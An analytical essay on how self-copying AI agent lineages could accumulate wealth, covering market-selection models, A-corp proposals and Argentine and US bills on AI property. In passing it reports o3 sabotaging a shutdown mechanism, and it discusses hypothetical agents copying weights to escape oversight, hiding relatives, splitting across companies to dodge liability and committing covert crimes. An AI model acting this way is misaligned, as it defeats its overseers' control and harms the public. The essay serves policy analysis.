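Say the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Agent X believes this, while agent Y thinks the coin is fair, and they start with equal wealth. Both save the same fraction of it, and each bets those savings in proportion to what it believes. The market price of a claim that pays 1 on heads is then the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, 0.55. After each toss, an agent's wealth share changes by this rule:

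new share = old share × the probability it gave to the result ÷ the market price of that result

X's share rises to 54.5 percent (50 × 0.60 ÷ 0.55) if the coin lands heads and falls to 44.4 percent (50 × 0.40 ÷ 0.45) if it lands tails. After 60 heads and 40 tails, X holds 88 percent.

When investors also differ in patience, Blume and Easley combine the two traits in a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs

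The discount factor is the value an agent puts today on one unit it will get next period. The error measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the true ones, and is 0.020 for Y. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. A correct agent with a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.0513. If Y's discount factor is 0.97, its index is −0.0506, and it slowly drives out the correct agent because its greater patience outweighs its error.

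The same survey describes a 1992 result in which each investor follows a rule for how much to save and what to buy. The investors don't have to be rational or want anything in particular. If one investor's rule gives their wealth share the highest expected growth rate, that investor ends up with all the wealth. This is the same wealth-share equation, with a market setting the returns.

A high average return does not guarantee survival. Blume and Easley discuss earlier work in which overconfident traders earned more on average than sensible ones because they took more risk. They show that the wealth share of such traders still goes to zero. Their proof assumes a fixed number of traders, whereas the number of agents in a lineage would change. It therefore does not show how a lineage would fare if it kept using the winnings of old risk-taking agents to start new ones.

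### Where these results stop applying

The 2006 theorem requires complete markets, meaning that investors can insure against or bet on any event. The markets available to AI agents are far from complete. For instance, nobody sells a freelance agent insurance against a ban from its only marketplace. Blume and Easley found that without complete markets, sensible investors can lose out to foolish ones. If optimists push up the price of an asset, sensible investors may see such poor returns that they save less. Their choice is reasonable, but saving less drives them out of the market. Something similar could happen if lineages that overvalue copies bid up the price of hardware.

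The theorem also assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits. In an economy that keeps growing, survival also depends on how quickly an investor's desire for more fades as it gets richer. In a case that Blume and Easley work out, each investor has a number, always below 1, that is higher the more slowly this desire fades, and its survival index rises by that number times the economy's growth rate. With growth of 2 percent, an investor at 0.5 gains one percentage point on an investor at 0, about as much as it would gain from one percentage point more patience.

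Most people care much less about their second million than their first. An agent that values its millionth copy as much as its first would wait longer to spend, and so would gain a larger share of wealth in a growing economy. The same is true of an agent that wants as many happy people as possible. This kind of selection favors agents that value each additional gain as much as the last, whether or not they want copies of themselves.

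An agent's duty to its owner can also conflict with its survival. According to Blume and Easley, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends will almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow other policies have a chance of lasting forever. Agents that keep more for themselves may therefore outlast an agent that sends its developer as much as possible.

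### How slow selection is

Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth, and one grows at 10 percent a period while the other grows at 8 percent, perhaps because it spends 2 percent on something it values. After 100 periods the slower lineage still holds 14 percent of their combined wealth. Its share takes about 250 periods to fall to 1 percent, which, if a period is a year, is longer than most states have kept the same constitution.

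Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, reached a similar conclusion using a model with realistic figures. Investors who are wrong about the economy's growth lose out to correct investors with the same preferences, but the process is "excessively slow". Yan found that if preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is badly and persistently wrong can come to dominate.

Later work found faster selection. Fedyk and Walden, in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces*, show that selection can take much less time than the hundreds of years previously estimated when there are many possible outcomes. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found that in a market with many assets, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of their wealth in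 about 25 years, or roughly 11 percent a year. More assets presumably give better investors more of other investors' mistakes to profit from.

These estimates are compatible because the speed of selection depends on the gap in growth rates. Selection takes centuries when the gap is 2 percentage points a year and a few decades when it is 11. If agents can double their wealth in months, the gaps between them could be far wider than any between human investors, and a lineage could lose most of its share of wealth within a few years. Someone drafting property and debt rules can't assume that market competition will be too slow to matter, or that it will remove copy-maximizing lineages before they do harm.

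### Whether wanting copies is an advantage

Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution rewards short-run reproduction. Their warning assumes that agents which want to reproduce will do more of it, and the behavior of people and firms gives this some support. An agent that wants more copies just makes them, while one that wants to build hospitals has to work out that growing now will pay for more hospitals later, and then hold off building any.

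Shulman argued against this view in 2012 by comparing two civilisations that set out to settle the stars. The Locusts care only about spreading, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy people. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can spread just as fast, then turn to creating happy people once they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. Until then, their values only require them to store some instructions on each probe. Shulman guessed that this might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would put them about a hundredth of a light-year behind after a journey of ten billion light-years.

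Hanson agreed, provided the Eudaimonians had the foresight and self-control to wait. Shulman thought it would be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a human.

In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) generalized the argument: "What natural selection selects for is patience." Agents that care about the distant future have a reason to build wealth before spending it, whether they want copies, hospitals or paperclips. In the wealth-share equation, these agents all earn the best return they can and spend nothing, so their shares stay the same.

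The argument applies even to an agent that wants as many copies as possible. With 100 to spend and a price of 1 per copy, it can buy 100 copies now, or it can invest the money at 10 percent for 20 periods and then buy 673. Copying at a loss today is therefore short-sighted unless the agent values early copies for themselves or has reason to doubt that it can buy them later.

Christiano accepts that history looks different. Animals follow drives and do not plan far ahead, so evolution gave them drives to multiply. Organisations that value expansion for itself tend to outgrow others. People cannot pass on their values reliably, because children turn out differently and a foundation has to hire from the same pool as everyone else. Software agents that plan well and copy their goals exactly would avoid these limits on planning and on passing on values. Current language-model agents only partly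 fit that description, since their goals depend on training and instructions that nobody fully understands.

Others doubt that patience wins in practice. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* lists cases where long-term planning failed, including large, slow projects that lost to quick experiments and family fortunes that disappeared within three generations. The lost fortunes are weak evidence about agents, because a copy could inherit its parent's habits along with its money. The failed projects are more relevant, since an agent can be patient and still be wrong about what will be valuable in 50 years. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes all of Christiano's premises and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

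### Spending that cannot wait

Patient agents keep up with each other in wealth only if they can postpone spending on what they care about. An agent that wants to feed people alive today cannot invest the money for a century first, and one that supports a human household has to pay for food and other bills every month.

How much of its share of wealth a lineage loses by spending depends on whether the spending grows with its wealth. Suppose two lineages each start with 100 and earn 10 percent per period, and only one of them spends. If it spends 2 percent of its wealth each period, it grows at 8 percent and its share keeps falling. If it spends a fixed 2 each period, the return on 20 of its wealth covers the spending forever, and the other 80 compounds at the full 10 percent. Its share then falls from 50 percent towards 44 percent.

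The fixed bill is much harder on poor lineages. A lineage that starts with 15 earns only 1.5 in the first period, so it has to draw on its savings to pay the 2, and it runs out of money in the fifteenth period. Rich households and lineages can afford values that require spending now, while poor ones lose everything. The same arithmetic applies to any fixed fee that the law might impose on agents.

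A very small growth handicap hardly matters on the timescale of an economy. If a lineage starts with half the wealth and keeping its values slows its growth by one hundredth of a percentage point per period, it still has 49.8 percent after 100 periods. Shulman noted that in a long enough competition, even a tiny handicap would decide the outcome, but thought that the expansion of the universe limits how long the competition can last, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach.

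### Property that may not last

Saving makes sense only for an agent that expects to keep its savings. If an agent earns 10 percent a period but has a 5 percent chance each period of losing everything to a thief or a government, its expected wealth still grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 per period. The expected gain disappears when the chance of loss reaches about 9 percent. Above that, a patient agent does better to spend its money at once, including on any copies it wants.

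Bostrom and Shulman think insecurity could be severe. They point out that if wars, revolutions and confiscations keep happening at their usual intervals, but on digital timescales, an ordinary human lifetime would include an implausibly large number of them. An agent planning for the next century would have to keep its money through all of them.

The outcome also depends on whether the danger threatens savings or copies. A court can freeze one large account more easily than it can find ten thousand copies on servers in forty countries. If savings are at risk and copies are not, the safest way to hold wealth is to turn it into copies, and a lineage that tends to copy itself has an advantage over one that tends to save. Frequent seizures of agents' money, meant to stop lineages from growing rich, could therefore encourage them to multiply.

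### Resources that nobody owns yet

The case for waiting also depends on the things worth buying still being for sale later. If the first to arrive can take a resource without buying it, a saver who arrives late may find nothing left. Bostrom and Shulman observe that even in our own solar system, most resources are in space, where existing property arrangements offer no stable framework. They expect that a society with access to those resources could soon dwarf the others and might then be able to coerce them easily.

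Patient agents can respond by joining the rush for unclaimed resources. In Shulman's story, the Eudaimonians race exactly as the Locusts do, and for a while the two are hard to tell apart. So unclaimed resources need not change which lineages win, but they do change how everyone behaves, and the race itself may use up much of what there is to win. Shulman describes civilisations that take whole solar systems apart to get slightly faster rockets. Patient agents can stop racing once there is little left to claim.

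The race to claim sites hurts agents that refuse to join it, perhaps because they obey a limit on copying that others ignore. It also makes copies more valuable, because claiming a site requires being there. A copy that earns nothing from customers could still pay for itself by holding a site until its lineage can use it. Clear ownership, or an auction before anyone arrives, would remove this reason to copy.

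### Getting richer while owning a smaller share

Everything so far concerns shares of wealth, but a group can get richer even as its share falls. The researcher Matthew Barnett makes this point in the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post that argues that agents with legal rights to own property would have less reason to deceive people or rebel. Barnett expects a large population of law-abiding agents to raise human living standards through trade, invention and economies of scale, even as humans come to control less of the world.

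Suppose humans start with 100 units of wealth and agents with 10. Without the agents, human wealth would grow at 2 percent a year. With them, it grows at 4 percent, and the agents' wealth grows at 10 percent. After 50 years humans have 711, compared with 269 without the agents. On Barnett's view they have done well, even though their share of total wealth has dropped from 91 percent to 38 percent.

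The gain goes to people who own property. Barnett says that population growth especially helps owners of capital, and in Hanson's model wages fall, so people who live by their work could do badly. Access to some goods also depends on people's share of total wealth. If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on land, and the amount of land is fixed, then people whose share falls from 91 percent to 38 percent will have less than half as much land as before, even though they are seven times richer. People who already own land and keep it would avoid this.

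Barnett's critics in the same discussion were more worried about power. One argued that a fast-growing population of agents would gain political influence until it could remove the laws that protect the human minority. People might live very comfortably but have little say in anything, which the critic called "a golden cage". Barnett grants that humans would lose relative control, but asks why they should be entitled to keep it. Growth figures cannot settle this disagreement about values. But the claim about legal protection is a prediction, and if it comes true, humans could lose their absolute gains as well.

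Another critic doubted that agents with property would obey the law, because an agent that can own a factory still does better if it can also get away with crimes. The critic imagined an agent that would double its wealth if its human business partners fell ill, and that secretly releases a disease despite a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Barnett replied that for an agent of roughly human ability, crime risks punishment or shutdown, and honest trade is usually the better way to reach its goals. This reply depends on the authorities being able to catch and punish the agent, so it weakens as agents become more capable or spread themselves across many copies.

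Barnett argues that property rights limit copying without a quota, because scarce resources become expensive and people stop adding agents. The first critic answered that whoever creates an agent pays only a small part of its eventual cost to society. If each copy has to buy everything it uses at market prices, the lineage bears most of that cost. The objection is much stronger where copies can draw on public money or leave debts that nobody can collect.

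## Deciding who or what holds the property

A drafter who wants to make a copy pay for everything it uses first has to decide whose money the copy is spending. The owner could be the single running copy, its whole lineage, the model the copies run on, or a registered company. The choice determines whom a court can collect from and changes how much an agent gains by paying for another copy.

### Four possible owners

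Letting each running copy own property causes two problems, although it looks like the simplest rule because every copy can have its own wallet. First, many copies exist only briefly. In the home-internet story that opens *How to Count AIs*, FBI agents arrive three months later to ask about intrusions into a defense contractor's network, and by then some of the programs involved no longer exist. Second, if a program with $1,000 becomes two programs with identical memories, both have an equally good claim to be the original owner.

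If the lineage owns the money, a court doesn't have to decide which program is the original, and an agent can't get a second set of rights by copying itself. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar suggestion about rights in general, that closely related instances might share some of them instead of each having a full set. But descent is hard to prove, because someone would have to record every copy, and an agent could hide a relative by leaving it off the list. Descendants also change. An agent may receive new weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), instructions and memories, so Arbel and colleagues compare it to the ship of Theseus, which had its planks replaced one by one. Lineage ownership could make an agent hold money jointly with relatives whose goals it no longer shares.

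A model is easier to identify than a lineage, at least while its developer keeps the weights private. If anyone can download them, nobody has a list of the instances. Customers also run the same model for conflicting purposes, and if the model held the property, a fraud by one customer's agent could cost all the others their money. An agent would have little reason to earn, because its profits would go into a fund shared with millions of other instances. Somebody would have to manage that fund, most likely the developer, so in practice an AI company would probably end up as the owner.

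If a registered company holds the property, the law doesn't need to define a copy, a lineage or a model. The company owns whatever is in its name and can outlast every program that works for it. But someone must decide which programs may act for the company, and the company's boundaries may not match any real group of agents.

### Finding the human and finding the agent

Arbel and colleagues have worked out the company option in the most detail. They start from two problems a court would face after an AI system caused harm. The first, which they call thin identity, is connecting the act to a responsible human, much as banking rules connect an account to a customer. The second, thick identity, is identifying the agent that acted, meaning the group of programs that pursue a coherent set of goals together.

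They argue that identifying the human behind an AI agent is not enough. If a Walmart employee wanted to murder people and the law could punish only Walmart, the employee would have no legal reason not to. The people who deploy AI agents are often in Walmart's position, because they can't foresee or watch everything an agent does.

Their example of thick identity is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so a court has to tell them apart. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes, or give her savings to Betty before a court can take them. To deter these twins, a court has to punish both.

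On this view, the right owner depends on goals. Copies should count as one agent if they share a goal and as separate agents if their goals compete, even if their code is identical. Nobody can reliably read an AI system's goals from its code, and Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp so that courts would not have to try.

### How an A-corp works

An A-corp can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. AI systems run it, but identifiable humans must own it. The owners must disclose their ownership, and a change of owner takes effect only when it enters the public record.

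Control works through cryptographic keys, which are secret codes that produce signatures others can check. The AI manager receives a master key that lets it spend the company's money and sign its contracts. It can also issue tokens that give programs narrower powers, such as inspecting network settings or spending up to $100. A public registry lists the company's keys and can list their limits, so a bank can check in a fraction of a second whether a program may make a payment.

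Any act signed with a valid key or token counts as the A-corp's own act. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not use this defense for a program. The rule makes it risky to give a program too much authority.

The human owners would have limited liability. They could lose their stake in the company, but usually not their other property. Arbel and colleagues favor this because the owner often could not have prevented the harm, so making the owner pay would deter nothing, and because limited liability encourages people to register their agents. Courts could still reach an owner's personal assets if the owner had put too little capital into the company, mixed its money with their own, or used it to hide fraud. Owners would also be liable for wrongdoing they ordered. Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter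 rules, even unlimited liability, if they proved necessary.

Their first reason is weaker when an A-corp pays for its own copies. An owner may not foresee a particular accident, but can decide how much capital the company has and whether to let its manager copy itself.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with it, some agents will lie about who they are, and some businesses would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might share the liability.

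Without this requirement on sellers, unregistered copies could probably keep buying computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers to prefer registered customers anyway, because a court will enforce a contract with an A-corp. But a seller that collects a month's rent in advance has little left to enforce, and Dogariu and Pouwelse's file-sharing servers paid this way.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki favored banning companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also worried that such companies would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that large jurisdictions can require registration for access to their markets and computing power.

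### Whether each A-corp would act as one agent

*How to Count AIs* claims that A-corps would organise themselves into coherent agents, even though no human inspects their goals. Every agent needs money and computing power, and it would keep them in an A-corp. A manager that gave the master key to a program with different goals would soon lose the company's money to that program's projects, so it has a strong incentive to share full control only with programs whose goals match its own.

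Programs with partly different goals can still work for the company. Arbel and colleagues imagine two Claude instances, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it can at first let the other only research taxi prices, then widen the permission as trust grows. The Copenhagen instance may accept because it can do nothing without access to an A-corp.

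Some managers will trust the wrong program, and Arbel and colleagues expect selection to weed out the A-corps where this happens. If two programs with full control of an A-corp want different things, each will rush to spend the A-corp's money before the other does. The A-corp then runs out of money for computing and stops, so over time most surviving A-corps are those whose managers agree.

This is plausible for small companies with thin margins but less convincing for rich ones, whose secure income lets them survive years of internal conflict. Selection also works by letting companies fail, and a company that fails after causing harm can't compensate anyone. Arbel and colleagues offer a public simulation in which readers can change legal incentives and watch language models respond. The simulation provides evidence on whether agents react to penalties, but not on whether groups of agents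 become united.

Even if the claim is right, it doesn't rule out copy-maximizing lineages. An A-corp whose managers all want as many copies as possible is as coherent as one whose managers all want profit. Coherence makes an A-corp easier for a court to penalise, but doesn't improve its goals.

The human owner is a more direct check. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked how the managers spent money could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. An owner who wants dividends will also stop the managers from making copies that lose money. An owner might also let productive managers spend part of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Only that part would be the lineage's owned capital, so A-corps could hold most of the world's wealth while the lineages that ran them controlled little of it.

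This check depends on owners monitoring their managers. While copying is profitable, an owner can't easily tell a copy-maximizing manager from a good investor. A manager that expects the owner to withdraw cash also has a reason to spend it on copies first. Some owners may want more copies, as the manager does, rather than dividends.

### What a copy costs an A-corp

Arbel and colleagues also argue that an A-corp restrains copying because a new copy starts with no assets. The original has to give the copy permissions and a share of the company's money, and can't use that money for anything else. They apply this to an agent that secretly copies its weights to escape oversight, and compare weights without resources to DNA in a test tube.

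How much this restrains an agent depends on what the copy earns. Suppose an A-corp has $1,000, a copy costs $200 to start, and copies last 100 days on average. If each copy earns $1 a day after expenses, the company gets back only $100 of its $200, so a profit-seeking manager would buy none. A manager that kept buying copies anyway could afford nine before the remaining $100 was too little for another.

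If each copy clears $3 a day, the company gets back $300 in 100 days. The same $200 invested at 10 percent a year would have earned only about $5 in that time. This opportunity cost is far smaller than the gain, so both managers would copy as fast as their money allowed.

The requirement to fund each copy therefore limits how fast profitable copying can proceed, and unprofitable copying stops when the money runs out. This requirement doesn't discourage an agent that values copies for their own sake, because that agent is buying something it wants. But the agent's losses shrink its capital, which keeps it from ending up with most of the wealth. Any rule that made it bear those losses would have the same effect.

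### When new A-corps are cheap

A lineage might avoid some of those losses by putting each copy into its own A-corp. Arbel and colleagues respond in a footnote that they expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage such splitting, and that they think it would interfere with the company's internal work. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

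AT&T would need people to keep all those subsidiaries' books and write contracts between them. Agents could do most of this work themselves at little cost, so the comparison may not hold for long.

Suppose an A-corp has ten copies and $5,000, and each copy has a 2 percent chance each year of causing harm that costs more than the whole company owns. The chance that at least one copy does so is about 18 percent, so the company's expected loss is about $915 a year. If each copy instead has its own A-corp with $500, and courts treat the companies separately, the total expected loss falls to $100 a year. Splitting saves money if each of the nine extra companies costs less than about $90 a year.

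If ten copies each held property through a separate company, the registry would list ten owners, although the copies share a goal and act as one agent. This is the same problem as the twins who cover for each other. Selection would not correct it, because each company is perfectly united. If one person owned all ten companies, the public record would expose the connection, but an agent could pay ten different people to sign.

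An A-corp is a good way to identify an agent only if A-corps are expensive to form or courts can treat companies under common control as one. Otherwise, the most successful lineages may be those that are best at splitting themselves across many companies.

### Copies that share a goal and copies that compete

An agent's motive to copy itself also depends on whether it cares who achieves its goal. Arbel and colleagues call a goal indexical if it counts only when the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, an AI agent may want to help users itself, or it may only want them to get help from anyone who can give it.

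Suppose a copy costs $200 and clears $300 over its lifetime, and the agent wants money only as a means to its goal. Whether the agent pays for the copy depends on both its goal and the ownership rule:

| Owner of what the copy earns | Agent that wants the outcome, whoever achieves it | Agent that wants to achieve it itself |
|---|---|---|
| The copy | Pays, because the copy will spend the $300 on the same goal | Refuses, because it loses $200 to a rival |
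| The lineage, with every copy free to spend | Pays, if its relatives still share the goal | Pays only if it can spend enough before its relatives do |
| The model, through one fund for all instances | Usually refuses, because most of the money goes to other goals | Refuses, because it gets almost nothing back |
| A company whose master key the agent holds | Pays | Pays, but gives the copy little authority |

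An agent with a self-directed goal may thus still make many copies and treat them as employees, as long as it can keep what they earn. Even where copies own their earnings, the agent could lend a copy the $200 and ask for repayment with interest, if a court would enforce the loan.

The ownership rule also affects which goals spread. If copies own what they earn and loans are hard to enforce, agents with self-directed goals leave far fewer descendants than agents that readily fund others. Copies tend to inherit their parent's goals, so after several generations most agents would be willing to fund their copies. They may still stop copying when more copies no longer serve the shared goal, so they aren't necessarily copy-maximizing.

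There is little evidence about which kind of goal current models have. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. But the models may just have responded to a more dramatic prompt, and the experiment did not test whether they would give money to a copy.

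Shulman describes the extreme case of shared goals, a superorganism of copies willing to be deleted for the sake of the group. It could save the state of an uploaded worker at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete that copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. Regularly replacing copies from the same saved state would also stop their values from drifting apart.

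Even an upload that cared only about its own descendants would have a reason to build a group whose members care about each other as much as themselves. If A creates B and C and cares about them equally, A does best when B and C share that equal concern. Legal title hardly matters in such a group, because any member would hand over its money when another could use it better.

Shulman expected superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market. Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, arguing that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains at lower cost. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay to live. Copies would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft by other lineages, and extending those rights to dealings within a lineage would cost little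 more.

Hanson also thought that keeping copies alike would reduce innovation. A copy that is best on average across many tasks may be worse at each task than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge what specialists have learned. Successful species and organisations tend to have strong loyalty in small groups and much weaker loyalty in large ones.

Hanson's point about scale seems right for lineages whose copies do different work for a long time. But Hanson accepts that near-identical copies trained for the same job would find it easier to coordinate. A drafter should therefore expect small groups of new copies to act as one owner, however their property is registered, and large, old lineages to contain rivals. Company ownership can adapt as copies diverge better than a fixed rule that assigns property to copies or lineages, but it also lets agents choose whichever grouping exposes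 them to the least loss.

### The Argentine bill on automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed a companies law that would allow for firms run by AI. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports that it would replace a law in force since 1972 and add automated companies and decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which members govern through software. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise DAOs, and Arbel and colleagues see those laws as a step towards A-corps.

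The government's May draft, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), defines a company as one or more persons who undertake to contribute to a lawful activity, share in its benefits and bear its losses. Under this definition, an AI system could run a company but not own it unless another provision made the system a person. The same article lets a company's statutes direct its profits to any purpose. A founder could presumably direct all the profits to making more copies of the agent that runs the company, which would remove the check provided by owners who want dividends.

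Accounts of the bill differ on whether it makes AI a legal person. *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a news agency report carried by ABC Color, says that it does and cites experts who warn of a "laboratory of artificial impunity". Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's companies inspectorate, told Perfil in *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the press had exaggerated the bill and that AI is not yet a subject of law there, though he favors giving it legal personality in order to regulate it. The draft's definition of a company fits Vítolo's reading of the bill better.

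In *Algocracia y DAO*, the legal scholar Fossaceca explains that an administrator of one of the new digital organisations is liable for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the statutes or instructions. The promoter is jointly liable. If these are the only grounds, an administrator who followed the rules would not pay for unexpected harm caused by the software, so a victim might have to rely on the promoter or the organisation's assets.

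A Senate committee began debating the bill on 24 June 2026. The debate stalled until the government's allies revived it in August, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. Specialists who spoke to the committee that month took different positions, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. The bill had not become law by the end of September.

The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate proposal in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, also covers automated companies and DAOs. It provides for registration within 24 hours and for identifying a company's real owners. Fast registration would make it easier for a lineage to split itself into many companies, but identifying the owners would make the split easier to detect.

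### US states that bar AI ownership

Several US states have instead moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law denying it in 2022, and Utah passed one in 2024 that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. Neither law has a separate clause on property, but something that is not a legal person can't ordinarily hold title. Both laws leave companies as legal persons, so their wording may not rule out a human-owned company that uses AI managers. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September 2026 to confirm that AI cannot be a person or be used to avoid criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

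Ohio's proposal is much more detailed. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. It would also prevent companies from appointing an AI system as an officer, director or manager, which would rule out A-corps. Owners or users would be responsible for harm their systems caused, and developers for defects. Courts could hold the people behind a company liable if, for example, they had deliberately given it too little capital to pay for damage.

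The bill has not become law. The legislature's status page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, showed it in a House committee in August 2026. In November, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state was unlikely to pass AI rules before the December deadline. Ohio bills lapse if they don't pass by the end of the two-year session.

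Under the Ohio bill, an agent's assets would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The developer, deployer and operator could be three different people, and the bill doesn't rank them. If an agent had paid for its own copies over several generations, the person who deployed the first one might not know that the later ones existed. That person could legally own a fortune without having the keys needed to spend it, and the copies could keep spending it until someone made the sellers of computing power refuse their money.

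## Dividing assets among copies

A new copy of an agent needs some of the agent's money to start work, whoever legally owns that money. Either the agent that makes the copy or a law has to set how much the copy gets and what it can later claim from its relatives. Most possible rules only move money within a lineage, but a rule that pays every copy for existing lets a lineage take money from outsiders by copying itself.

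### Five ways to divide 160

Suppose an agent has 160 and makes one copy. Leaving out the price of the copy, five possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Parent has | Copy has | Shared fund has | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts, with an endowment the parent chooses (here 20) | 140 | 20 | 0 | 160 |
| Compulsory equal split | 80 | 80 | 0 | 160 |
| Everything to one copy | 0 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
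| Common pool | 0 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Separate accounts, with a levy of 30% on anything above 100 | 128 | 20 | 12 | 160 |

Dividing assets among copies doesn't change a lineage's total wealth. If a lineage with 160 spends 20 to make a copy, it has 140 left under every division rule. The division doesn't affect its income either, as long as all its money earns the same return. At 10 percent, a lineage with 160 earns 16 whether one copy holds the money or forty do. Since a lineage's share of wealth depends on its return and its spending, a division rule affects that share only if it changes one of them.

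The same software can work under different rules. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, ran a simulation in which 16 route-planning agents and one copy of each worked for eight customers. Under one set of rules, each copy was a new supplier that kept its own pay. Under another, the original agent collected all the pay, while temporary programs without accounts did the jobs and then disappeared. Under the last, each copy took over the original agent's standing commitments but none of its money.

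All three runs completed the same 64 jobs with identical routes and completion times, and differed only in payments and duties. The original agents started with empty accounts, so they had no balance to pass on or withhold. The simulation shows that software can apply such rules, but not how agents would respond to them.

### When a copy needs a minimum amount to earn

Division does matter when a copy needs a minimum amount of money to earn anything. It might have to pay rent in advance, or put down a deposit before clients will hire it. Suppose the minimum is 50, and a copy with at least that much earns 10 percent per period on everything it holds.

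| How a lineage divides 160 | Copies that can earn | Income per period |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 2 | 16 |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 130, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 13 |
| 53.33, 53.33, 53.33, 0 | 3 | 16 |

If a lineage splits its money equally between two copies, both can still work. If both copies split equally again, the four resulting copies have 40 each, which is too little for any of them to work. Giving most of the money to one copy leaves that copy able to earn.

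A compulsory equal split therefore limits how often a lineage can copy itself without new income, and heavy copying ruins poor lineages much sooner than rich ones. A lineage with 160 can double only once if each copy needs at least 50. A lineage with 5,000 can double six times, which leaves 64 copies with about 78 each, and a seventh doubling would put them all below the minimum.

One of the four copies with 40 each could rescue the other three by giving them its money. Copies with the same goal would presumably do this if the law allowed it. Equal splits do lasting harm only when copies are not allowed to recombine their money, or no longer trust each other enough to do so.

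The file-sharing servers of Dogariu and Pouwelse had a similar threshold for having a child, which was 160 days of rent for a server with the middle caution setting. A parent with exactly that much keeps 90 days of rent and its child starts with 70, so neither can have a child until it receives more money. In the run without income, no server born with less than 160 days of rent ever had a child.

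Equal division is better when each copy can find only a little well-paid work. If a copy earns 20 percent on its first 40 and 5 percent on anything above that, a single copy with 160 earns 14, while four copies with 40 each earn 32. A law that fixed one division for every trade would be wrong for many of them. A parent that chooses the endowment can adapt it to the work, but it will do so to serve its own goals. A parent that wants as many copies as possible would give each one just enough to keep running, even if a larger endowment would earn more. This lowers the lineage's income, so separate accounts do not help it gain wealth.

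Leaving everything with one copy also concentrates the risk of theft. If a thief has a 5 percent chance per period of emptying any given account, the lineage expects to lose 8 out of 160 however it divides the money. But its chance of losing everything falls from 1 in 20 with one account to 1 in 160,000 with four equal accounts, if the thefts are independent. Near-identical copies probably share the same security flaws, so the real protection would be weaker.

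In Dogariu and Pouwelse's system, a server that was about to shut down sent its money to the richest surviving server, because that server was the most likely to be able to afford a new copy. They warn that an attacker who took over the richest server would also receive the money sent to it.

### Three kinds of wallet

Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements between a developer and the copies of an agent it has released. With independent wallets, each copy keeps what it earns. With a shared wallet, all copies pay into and draw on one account that the developer set up. In the dual-wallet model, each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a second wallet it shares with the developer.

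| Wallet model | What a copy keeps | What the developer gets | The developer's hold over copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Everything it earns | Nothing | None |
| Shared | Whatever it can draw | Whatever the developer withdraws | Can stop it by emptying the wallet |
| Dual | Its balance up to a threshold, and part of anything above | A share of the surplus | Can slow it by setting a high levy at the start |

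Of the three arrangements, independent wallets make a lineage hardest to stop. A developer who wants income would choose one of the other two, but Qu and colleagues expect a few developers to release fully independent agents as open-ended experiments, as happened with Bitcoin.

A shared wallet favors the developer, who gets the same kind of control as the human owner of an A-corp. It also helps copies that earn little in a given month, since they can draw on what the others have earned. But if one key is enough to spend from the wallet, any copy that holds the key could also empty it.

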